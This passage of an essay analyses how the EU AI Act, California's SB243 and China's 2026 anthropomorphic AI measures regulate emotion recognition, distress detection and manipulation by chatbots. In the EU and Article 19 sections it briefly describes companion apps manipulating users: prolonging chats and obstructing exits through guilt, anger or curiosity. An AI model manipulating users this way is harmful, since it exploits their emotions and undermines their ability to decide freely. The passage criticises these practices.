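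The European Union has regulated emotion recognition and manipulation while researchers still disagree about the theory. Its AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's face, body or behaviour. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban and the Act's ban on manipulative techniques have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur). Both remain in the Act as amended in July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including permitted emotion recognition, until 2 December 2027, as the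 law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 44* of the Act's preamble, available on the European Commission's website. They had "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of such systems, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and within one person. They also criticised the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Their position on signatures is close to the population view.

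These doubts apply wherever emotion recognition is used, but the ban covers only workplaces and schools. A shop may still use a camera that cannot recognise anger. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls this a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle. The recital's other reason, that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, better explains the narrow scope. It is a good reason for a ban, but it would apply equally to a detector that worked.

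The ban mostly does not cover distress detectors in chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude inferring emotions from written text. What people write about their feelings also varies between cultures, so the exclusion makes more sense as a judgement about intrusiveness than about accuracy. The guidelines also allow an employer to detect a raised voice as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the distinction between an expression and an emotion is slight, and that the guidelines do not separate emotions from moods.

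The ban on manipulation assumes a lot about how manipulation works. It covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that aim to distort behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This is closest to Renzo's account, in which manipulators interfere with people's reasoning, but the ban adds a harm requirement. A cue detector could provide evidence about the technique, but a regulator would need something like a controlled experiment to establish what people would otherwise have decided. A companion app that keeps a user chatting for 15 extra minutes would probably fall outside the ban because the harm is too small.

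Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list emotional distress. Regulators could use the provision against an app that harmed insecure teenagers by exploiting their age, but would need other grounds to act against one that targeted an adult in severe distress.

### Measuring suicidal thoughts in California

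The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, enacted in 2025, requires companion chatbot platforms to have protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. It also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but that sentence does not specify a method or a required level of accuracy.

The duty assumes that suitable methods exist. Clinicians have questionnaires and interviews supported by evidence, but these depend on someone answering direct questions. Their success in a clinic doesn't show that a classifier can find the same thoughts in a conversation about homework. It is also unclear what the classifier should detect. *SB 300 (Padilla)*, a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), describes the law as covering suicidal ideation "expressed by users". Expressed thoughts are easier to detect than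 unexpressed ones, but an operator could detect them well and still miss every user who doesn't mention having them.

An operator that tries to find the silent users has to analyse more of what people write. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that this could mean processing and keeping sensitive mental health information, which is in tension with privacy law. The chatbot law also lets people sue if a violation injures them, so a court may have to decide what counts as evidence-based before psychologists do.

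Two 2026 bills to amend the law did not resolve this. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) shows that SB 300 went to the inactive file on 30 August. SB 1119 passed the Assembly the next day, but it was drafted to change a different section, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

### Emotions and dependence in China

Chinese regulators at first proposed a much more direct duty. Their December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers would have had to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, while protecting their privacy, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. This assumed that providers could measure both emotion and dependence, and that each had a recognisable extreme.

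The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 without that explicit duty. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify safety risks to users. A provider that discovers extreme mood swings in a user must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as self-harming, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

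The change is smaller than it looks, because providers cannot discover extreme moods without some way of detecting them. Official safety assessments must also examine how well providers identify users in extreme states. But several duties begin only when a provider discovers something, so a provider with an insensitive detector would be required to act less often. The wording also fits some users badly, such as someone who has calmly decided to die. That person shows no mood swing, so the provider would have to recognise the danger from what they say.

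The measures forbid providers from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. To apply this rule, a regulator must judge whether a decision was reasonable, and a chatbot that manipulated someone into a sensible choice would fall outside it. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, think the measures need better definitions of their core concepts. They also propose considering users' mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable. That could protect distressed adults not covered by the special rules for children and the elderly, but providers would then need to assess users' mental condition, which raises all the difficulties of detecting distress.

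Some of the rules avoid these difficulties by regulating what providers do. Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by carrying on the conversation. That would cover many of the companion apps' farewell tactics, whether they work through guilt, anger or curiosity. Providers must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's translation applies it to everyone.) California's governor also signed child-protection bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Time-based rules can be applied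 without a theory of dependence, but they will interrupt people who are happily writing a novel and won't help someone who despairs within ten minutes.
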